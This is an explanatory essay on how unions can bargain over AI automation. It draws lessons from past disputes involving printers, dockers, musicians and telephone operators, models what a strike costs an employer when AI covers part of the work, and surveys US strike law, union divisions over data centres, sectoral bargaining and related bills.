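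Between 1920 and 1940 the telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in more than half of its network, which eliminated most of the jobs. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared American cities that converted at different times. They found that young women who entered the labour market afterwards were no less likely to be employed, because offices and service businesses were hiring. But ten years later, the existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working.

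New York's printers experienced the reverse, because their contract protected people already in the trade and closed it to newcomers. Critics of such deals say unions sell the next generation's jobs, and in a sense the printers did. But the next generation can train for something else, while a 50-year-old operator or printer has skills that nobody else will pay for. If other jobs are plentiful, a union that protects its existing members is protecting those who would otherwise lose most.

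Workers can also lose a strong bargaining position quickly. At the end of the Second World War, New York's lift operators could paralyse the city by striking. Passengers then learned to operate the lifts themselves. Freeman reports that there were more than 24,000 operators in 1950 and that their number had fallen by 55% by 1970. Their union won severance pay, pensions and retraining for some of them, but could not slow the change.

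### What the disputes have in common

| Workers | Skill the machine replaced | Could they stop production? | Did employers need them to run it? | The trade | Jobs ten to twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midland knitters, 1811–16 | Knitting stockings to shape | Only by breaking frames | Yes, or cheaper workers | Brief rises in rates | More frames, very low pay |
| Yorkshire croppers, 1812 | Finishing woollen cloth | Only by breaking frames | No | None | Under a quarter in full work within five years; trade disappeared |
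| Musicians, 1942–44 | Live performance | Yes, for new records | Yes, to make the records | Recording resumed for a royalty fund | Theatre and radio jobs did not recover |
| West Coast dockers, 1960 | Handling loose cargo | Yes | Yes | Work rules for $29 million and a pay guarantee | Fewer jobs, still well paid |
| New York printers, 1962–74 | Setting type | Yes in 1962, partly in 1974 | For a few years | Control of automation for jobs for life | Trade almost gone |
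| London printers, 1986 | Setting type | No, once Wapping opened | No | Compensation | Trade almost gone |
| Telephone operators, 1920–40 | Connecting calls | Rarely tried | Only a few | None | Most jobs gone where exchanges converted |

New York's printers and dockers won security for a generation of workers while their occupations nearly disappeared, which Freeman calls "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism". None of the unions in the table kept its trade at its old size. The successful ones got money or security for existing workers, usually by giving employers more freedom to use machines.

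Seven groups are too few to prove a rule, and they are not independent. Both sets of printers faced much the same technology, and Murdoch knew what had happened in New York. The groups' trades might also have shrunk for reasons other than the new machines. Many of New York's newspapers would have closed even without computers, and jet aircraft took passengers and some cargo from the city's docks.

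Machines do not always shrink a skilled trade. When the Linotype arrived in the 1880s, it set type much faster than a person could by hand. Newspapers used it to print more pages, and *The American Postal Worker* reports that the number of printing jobs grew. The printers' union had also insisted that its members operate the new machine. Decades later, some Linotype operators at the *Tribune* refused to move to the tape-driven machines. According to Solidarity's *Recalling the ITU*, a printer's memoir, the company then won the right to hire trainees off the street. The trainees got the new work, and the operators had to move elsewhere as the Linotypes disappeared.

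A programmers' union could make the same mistake by forbidding members to use AI tools. The Linotype of the 1880s is a more useful precedent, provided that cheaper software makes customers want much more of it, as cheaper typesetting led publishers to print more pages.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Most of the older machines spread slowly. Automatic telephone switching was invented in the 1880s, but AT&T took nearly a century to automate its operators' work, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) point out in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Containers carried only 3% of New York's general cargo in 1966, ten years after the first service began, because they needed new ships, cranes and terminals. The delay gave dockers time to negotiate and older men time to retire. Sound films were the exception, and theatres lost 81% of their musicians' jobs in eight years.

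Employers can adopt AI quickly, which makes it more like sound films than containers. A company can give a new model to 5,000 employees in an afternoon without building anything. Reorganising their work may still take years, which would help to explain why the Danish study found no early effect on pay or hours. But a union cannot rely on that delay, and an employer that could cut jobs next month will see a job guarantee as expensive if it saves money only when workers retire. At *The Washington Post*, the number of printers fell by about 7.5% a year between the first buyouts and 1980. At that rate, a publisher would need nine years to lose half of the jobs it wanted to cut.

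The technology can also change completely before a contract expires. The printers' 1963 terms, for example, concentrated on paper tape, but photographic typesetting later replaced the Linotypes that the tape was meant to drive. The 1974 contract stayed useful much longer because it guaranteed jobs to named people, whatever machines the papers bought. The dockers' pay guarantee was similar. A newsroom clause that bans AI from writing stories is more like the limits on tape, and a promise of no layoffs is more like the 1974 guarantee.

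The largest difference between AI and the earlier machines is how many occupations AI affects at once. The women who might have become telephone operators found clerical jobs, which are among the jobs AI can now do. The cinema musicians had fewer alternatives, partly because the Depression began soon after they lost their jobs. In 1929 symphony orchestras had 20 applicants for every vacancy, and hundreds of musicians travelled to Los Angeles to compete for about 200 jobs recording film music. If AI reduces hiring in law, software, translation and administration at the same time, young people who cannot enter one profession may not find openings in another. An agreement that protects only existing staff would then do more harm to the next generation than the printers' contract did.

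The recording ban is the closest precedent for creative workers who want to withhold their work from AI companies, but these workers are in a weaker position than the musicians were. The record companies needed new songs once their stockpiles ran out after a year or two. AI companies already have decades of books, pictures and recordings, and a model trained on them does not wear out. Withholding new work would hurt AI companies mainly where they need something recent or specialised, such as current news or a living actor's voice.

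The Wapping dispute remains relevant because AI can also let one group of employees do another's work. London's journalists could replace compositors by typing into a computer. A product manager with a coding agent may be able to replace some programmers, and a programmer with an image generator may be able to replace some designers. If the 100 designers at the games studio went on strike, the result might depend on whether its programmers agreed to generate the artwork, which is a practical argument for putting both groups in the same bargaining unit.

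These precedents give little support to the idea that people form unions because machines threaten their jobs. The American musicians and printers had organised in the nineteenth century, and the West Coast dockers won their power in a 1934 strike, long before containers. When sound films and the Depression took musicians' jobs, membership of their union fell by nearly a third, from 146,326 in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934, though it later recovered.

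## Bargaining power as AI improves, and the disagreement among unions

London's newspaper printers went on strike in 1986 after Rupert Murdoch had equipped a plant that could run without them. Some people think AI is putting knowledge workers in the same position, and that they should bargain while employers still need them. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* applies this argument to AI researchers. Companies pay these researchers enormous sums because few other people can do their work, but the researchers are trying to build systems that could do it instead. If they succeed, Lovely argues, they will lose their leverage before other workers do.

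Applied to knowledge workers in general, the argument has four premises:

1. A strike works because the employer loses the strikers' work.
2. AI can do some of that work during the strike.
3. AI will keep improving, so each strike will cost the employer less than the last.
4. Terms that workers win now will still protect them after their leverage has gone.

The first three premises imply that strikes are getting weaker, but that is a reason to hurry only if the fourth is also true.

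### How employers have used AI during strikes

In December 2024 nearly 500 journalists at *The Guardian* struck over the planned sale of its sister paper, *The Observer*. Managers allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and describe photographs, though management disputes the details (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026, *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*). Union members found some of the headlines "weird", according to Vogt and Subasinghe, lawyers who work for international labour organisations. Earlier that year, the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* printed an AI-generated illustration almost 16 months into a strike, and the union filed a grievance (Common Dreams, *'AI Will Not Scab Us'*).

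When the Tech Guild struck at *The New York Times* in November 2024, Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI company Perplexity, offered the paper his company's services. He later said he had meant technical support on a busy day, not replacing journalists or engineers. Vogt and Subasinghe point out that technical support was the work the strikers had stopped doing.

These cases support the second premise only weakly. A few headlines and one picture are a small part of a newspaper, and there is no sign that AI decided any of the disputes. Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* found no journalists' union that reported losing members to AI. But all three incidents date from 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since, so a newspaper strike now would be a harder test for the union.

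### What a month's strike costs the employer

Suppose two translation agencies each employ 50 translators at $6,000 a month, and each bills customers $800,000 a month for their work. The translators at both agencies strike for a month to demand a 10% pay rise, which would cost each agency $30,000 a month. During the strike, one agency can use AI to do 30% of the work, and the other can use it to do 90%. Neither agency pays the strikers, and their other costs stay the same.

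| | AI does 30% of the work | AI does 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost | $560,000 | $80,000 |
| Wages saved | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Effect of the strike on the agency | Loses $260,000 | Gains $220,000 |

The 30% agency loses almost as much in a month as the rise would cost in nine, so it has a good reason to settle. The 90% agency makes money from the strike and may conclude that it doesn't need most of its translators.

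If the strikers normally bring in R a month, their wages are W, and AI can maintain a share a of that income, a month's strike costs the employer (1 − a)R − W. With these figures, the cost falls to zero when a reaches 62.5%, so a strike can stop costing an employer money long before AI can do all of the work. The formula leaves out customers who never come back, which would make the strike more expensive, perhaps much more.

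It also assumes that the agency can sell 90% of the work without the other 10%. Suppose instead that every contract needs some checking that AI cannot do, and that customers will not accept the work without it. Then each agency loses the full $800,000, or $500,000 after the saving on wages, and an improvement in AI from 30% to 90% of the work does not weaken the strike.

An agency that needed people only for checking would probably have cut its staff already. If it kept five translators, a strike by them could stop $800,000 of work while saving the agency only $30,000 in wages. They would have nearly three times the leverage that 50 translators had at the 30% agency, until the agency found five other people who could check German. Better AI can therefore strengthen a union's position while leaving it with few members to protect, as containers did for dockers' unions.

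### Who can still stop the work

It is uncertain how long people will be needed to check AI's work. When the people who normally check it are on strike, managers can do some of the checking, or the employer can publish without it. Columbia Journalism Review reported that managers at *The New York Times* rejected or changed the journalists' proposal to make human oversight compulsory. Without that obligation, a publisher is freer to fill its pages with AI's work during a strike.

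In some professions the law requires a qualified person to take responsibility for the work. An American public company can't file its annual accounts without an independent accountant's audit report, however much of the audit AI has done. But a partner in the accounting firm usually signs the report, and would not be in a bargaining unit with the junior auditors. So the requirement protects the partner's position more than it helps the juniors to strike.

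Actors can withhold consent as well as labour, and their 2026 contract stops studios from using some digital replicas during a strike. Salaried translators and programmers have no similar right, because their employer normally owns what they write and can use it to train or instruct an AI system.

Public sympathy is a weaker substitute for lost bargaining power because the employer loses nothing unless customers act on it, as the cinema musicians found.

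Workers who build and maintain AI systems might be able to withhold work on the technology that could replace workers. Lovely reports that some Google DeepMind staff who want a union have considered "research strikes", in which they would hold back important improvements to products such as Gemini but continue with minor ones to avoid detection. Existing models would keep running, so Google would lose progress before it lost any sales. Google would also have no reason to settle until it knew about the strike. American staff who copied the idea would take a greater legal risk. The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* states that the law does not protect workers who plan to strike, return and strike again, and generally does not protect deliberate slowdowns.

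Workers can also lose leverage by believing they have none. Rutgers' *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power* describes research finding that the idea that AI is inevitable, spread by technology companies and the press, significantly affected the actors' contract negotiations. An organiser who tells members that AI will soon make strikes useless might persuade them to act quickly, or might equally persuade them to accept whatever the employer offers.

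### Whether workers should act now

Staff who start organising a union now may still have less bargaining power by the time they negotiate a contract. Suppose AI's share of the work at the agency where it now does 30% rises by 15 percentage points a year. If the translators need 20 months to negotiate a first contract, as Politico's journalists did, the share will have reached 55%, and a month's strike will cost the agency $60,000 instead of $260,000. They could strike before they have a union, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that the law protected non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing workshop. But without a union, they would have nobody to negotiate or enforce a contract.

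Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the workers win. The employer can reverse a pay rise in the next negotiation, when the union is weaker. A guarantee of jobs for named people can last much longer, as it did for New York's printers. Translators who think their leverage is about to fall should therefore care more about job guarantees and severance that continue after the contract expires than about this year's pay.

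The argument for striking early doesn't account for the risk that an agency which had put off using AI might adopt it to get through the strike, find that it works, and keep it.

### Whether strikers get their jobs back

American law calls people who strike for better pay or conditions "economic strikers". Their employer may not dismiss them, but under the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph Co.* it may hire permanent replacements. If the 50 translators strike over pay and their agency permanently replaces 30 of them, only 20 can go back when the strike ends. The agency must offer the other 30 suitable jobs as they open up, unless they have found equivalent work elsewhere. OnLabor's *Some Sanity on Striker Replacements* points out that, for the worker, permanent replacement is often no different from being fired.

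People who strike against an employer's unfair labour practice, such as an unlawful refusal to bargain, have much better protection. All 50 translators could return, even if the agency had to dismiss their replacements.

A union that strikes because an employer refuses to bargain over buying AI may not know whether the strikers can be permanently replaced. The employer can replace them unless the law required it to bargain over the purchase, which would make the refusal an unfair labour practice. The law on whether it must bargain is unsettled, and the NLRB might not rule until long after the strike.

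It is also unclear whether an employer can permanently replace economic strikers with software. Gantt's *Automation as Retaliation* cites precedents for both sides. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that an employer needs "legitimate and substantial business justifications" for refusing to take strikers back, and suggested that improving efficiency might be one. The Sixth Circuit later let an employer refuse to take a striker back when the job was no longer economical. But the Second Circuit ruled against an employer that had secretly hired permanent replacements, because the secrecy suggested that it wanted to break the union.

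Gantt proposes that the NLRB presume retaliation whenever an employer automates strikers' jobs during a strike. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that it had already automated much of the work, or that the technology had improved enough during the strike to make automation cheaper than hiring people. An employer could prepare for such a rule by automating part of the work before each contract expired, so the presumption would mostly affect employers who had not planned ahead.

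The answer matters because the strikers' right to future vacancies would be almost worthless if software replaced them. A striker can take the job when a human replacement resigns or retires, but a job done by an AI system would never become vacant in this way.

International standards on replacing strikers are stricter than American law. A committee of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, treats hiring workers to break a strike outside essential services as a serious violation of freedom of association. Vogt and Subasinghe argue that using AI to replace strikers should count as the same violation, but the committee has not considered such a case, and its findings do not bind American courts. Britain bans employment agencies from supplying workers to cover for strikers, but the ban does not cover an employer's use of a chatbot.

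### Why unions disagree about AI

Building workers gain from AI in ways that office workers do not. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026. Other private non-residential construction spending was nearly 8% lower in June than a year earlier. Don Slaiman, the spokesman for Local 26 of the electricians' union, around Washington, D.C., says data centres provide at least half of the local's working hours. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports that a boilermakers' local in south-western Pennsylvania was assembling a class of more than 200 apprentices after recruiting none for four years.

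Construction unions have turned these gains into formal partnerships. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and, in April, an agreement covering a large data centre in Michigan. Unions also lobbied against a proposed moratorium on data centres in Maine and against ending a tax exemption in Virginia.

Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that if his members refused to build data centres, the centres "would still be getting built". That is a good argument against a boycott, because non-union contractors could do the work, but a poor one for lobbying against a moratorium, which would stop those contractors too. The better reason for the lobbying is that his members would lose jobs under a moratorium.

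The American Federation of Teachers works with AI companies for a different reason. It formed a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI, which gives teachers some influence over a technology that many of their pupils already use. Its president, Randi Weingarten, does not support a national moratorium on building data centres, although she appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for one. Teachers may also feel less threatened than translators, since schools need adults to supervise children. Critics could reasonably worry that the union will find it harder to oppose companies that help train its members.

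The Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), whose members include software engineers, opposes data centres because of the technology they make possible. Slaiman argued in *The New York Times* in August that people who want to keep streaming films and using chatbots should support data centres. In September OPEIU's president, Tyler Turner, replied in *The Guardian* that unions should unite against building data centres.

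Turner is right that AI threatens many office workers, but blocking data centres is an indirect way to protect them. If Virginia refuses a data centre, an employer there can use AI that runs in Ohio. Restrictions would save many office jobs only if they were broad enough to make AI scarcer or more expensive everywhere. Electricians, however, lose work as soon as one project stops, so a single local dispute can hurt their union a lot while doing almost nothing for the office workers' union.

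Mills Rodrigo blames this division for AFL-CIO leaders' reluctance to side with the roughly 70% of Americans who oppose data centres in their area. Other unions have avoided the question by setting limits on particular uses of AI. National Nurses United, for example, opposes "unproven or unsafe AI in clinical settings", according to the Roosevelt Institute's *How Organized Workers Are Shaping AI Usage*.

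Even if all these unions agreed, federal law would stop electricians from using their leverage on behalf of office workers. It bans strikes that aim to force one employer to stop doing business with another. If electricians stopped building a data centre until its owner cut off a publisher that had replaced its journalists, the owner could dismiss them.

### Bargaining with a whole industry

An employer that limits its use of AI may lose business to rivals that don't. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models another reason for companies to automate more than is good for them. Suppose ten companies can each save $1 million a year by replacing staff with AI. Each company's dismissals also reduce what workers can spend, which costs the ten companies $1.5 million in profit, shared equally. A company that automates saves $1 million and bears only $150,000 of the loss from its own dismissals, so it is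 $850,000 better off for automating, regardless of what the others do. But if all ten automate, each saves $1 million and loses $1.5 million. A voluntary agreement to limit automation would not hold, because every company would profit from breaking it. This result holds only if the dismissed workers don't find similar pay elsewhere.

A binding agreement for the whole industry could solve both problems. In sectoral bargaining, one or more unions negotiate with many employers, and the agreement applies throughout an industry or region. A translation agency that agrees to pay 8 cents a word for corrections may lose customers to rivals that pay 5, but the rivals couldn't undercut it that way if every agency had to pay 8.

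American unions already bargain with groups of employers in Hollywood and in New York's hotels, where a contract agreed in May 2026 covers nearly 30,000 workers. But employers may refuse a union's proposal to bargain as a group, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* explains. Federal labour law also prevents states from creating their own bargaining systems for most private-sector employees, a rule known as preemption. In November 2026 the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposed that Congress lift preemption for bargaining with several employers over AI, so that states could create their own systems for it.

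States already have some power over workers whom the National Labor Relations Act excludes. *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026) reports that about 70,000 Massachusetts drivers for companies such as Uber won a union in spring 2026. The state's law requires the companies to bargain with a single union once enough drivers sign cards, and any agreement the state approves will cover every driver. California has passed a similar law.

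A state might be able to do the same for freelance translators and illustrators, who are also outside the Act. But they would be harder to protect, because an agency could send its contracts to a translator in another country, which isn't possible with a taxi ride in Boston.

States can also set up standards boards, on which workers, employers and officials recommend minimum conditions for an industry. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025) recommends these boards as a step states can take without waiting for Congress. A board for journalism could, for example, recommend that every publisher give 60 days' notice before introducing AI. MacDonald (2026), who works for Littler, a law firm that represents employers, argues in *Politics, Preemption, Minimum Labor Standards* that such laws do more than set minimum standards and unlawfully tilt the balance in bargaining.

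The Center for American Progress' *New Modeling Shows Sectoral Bargaining Could Dramatically Expand Union Coverage* estimates that sectoral bargaining could more than double the share of American workers under union contracts. But wider coverage would not necessarily make unions stronger. The Economic Policy Institute warns that many people would benefit without joining or paying dues, and that sectoral bargaining probably needs strong unions to begin with. Most programmers have no union, so if a law gave them sectoral bargaining now, few organisations would be ready to use it.

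### Bills and state laws

The Economic Policy Institute also wants Congress to strengthen ordinary collective bargaining, mainly through the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. The Center for American Progress supports the PRO Act and separate bills on automated management.

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PRO Act | Ban permanent replacement of strikers and fine employers who break labour law | Passed the House in 2020 and 2021, but never the Senate |
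| Public Service Freedom to Negotiate Act | Strengthen public employees' bargaining rights | Not law |
| No Robot Bosses Act | Stop employers from relying only on software for decisions such as dismissals | Not law |
| Stop Spying Bosses Act | Make employers disclose monitoring, and restrict it | Not law |
| "Trigger" laws in New York, California and Washington State | Let states regulate private-sector bargaining if federal law no longer does | Enacted, but federal law still takes precedence |

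The two bills on automated management would do little to stop employers from replacing workers with software. A publisher could buy an AI tool and dismiss 20 journalists without breaking the No Robot Bosses Act, as long as a manager made the decision. The PRO Act would help strikers more. It would ban employers from permanently replacing them and lift the ban on strikes in support of other employers' workers, but a court might have to decide whether the ban on permanent replacement covers software.

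The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* also suggests that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI. This could make a large difference to existing unions. If the law clearly obliged employers to negotiate before replacing staff with AI, a refusal would be an unfair labour practice, and employers could not permanently replace workers who struck over it.

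None of these federal bills is likely to pass soon. In *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, Rhinehart (2026), a former AFL-CIO lawyer, blames Republicans for repeatedly blocking labour reform. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. In December 2025 he issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, after Congress had declined to override state laws. The order cannot repeal state laws, but lawsuits and threats to federal funding may discourage states from passing new ones.

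European workers rely more on legislation. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains that data protection law already governs automated management there, and that newer rules are adding to it. In Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it. The think tank would also give workers, including those who change jobs often, a fund to spend on union membership, training or legal help.

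### The case against such rules

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, objects that standards boards and laws covering a single industry raise labour costs for every employer in it. If all translation agencies had to pay 8 cents a word for corrections, some customers would pay more and others would have fewer documents translated. Customers who could not afford translation before AI would lose the most.

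Economists add that workers as a whole may gain from automation even if it reduces their share of the economy. If national income rises from $100 to $120 while workers' share falls from 60% to 55%, they receive $66 instead of $60. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average American wages in this way. Rules that slowed automation could therefore cost workers money overall. But some workers can lose pay even when the average rises. If one translator's pay falls by $20,000 and nine other people's pay rises by $3,000 each, average pay rises by $700.

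Rules differ in how much they slow technology and whom they protect. A requirement of 60 days' notice delays a useful tool by two months, while a ban keeps it out until the ban ends. A promise of no layoffs protects people who already have jobs but may leave beginners without openings. A large publisher might welcome an expensive rule that a new competitor could not afford. Severance pay lets the employer use the tool and helps the people it replaces, and a minimum rate for corrections covers beginners as well as translators with 20 years' experience. People who have not yet been hired do not vote on union contracts, however, so unions will often prefer a promise of no layoffs.
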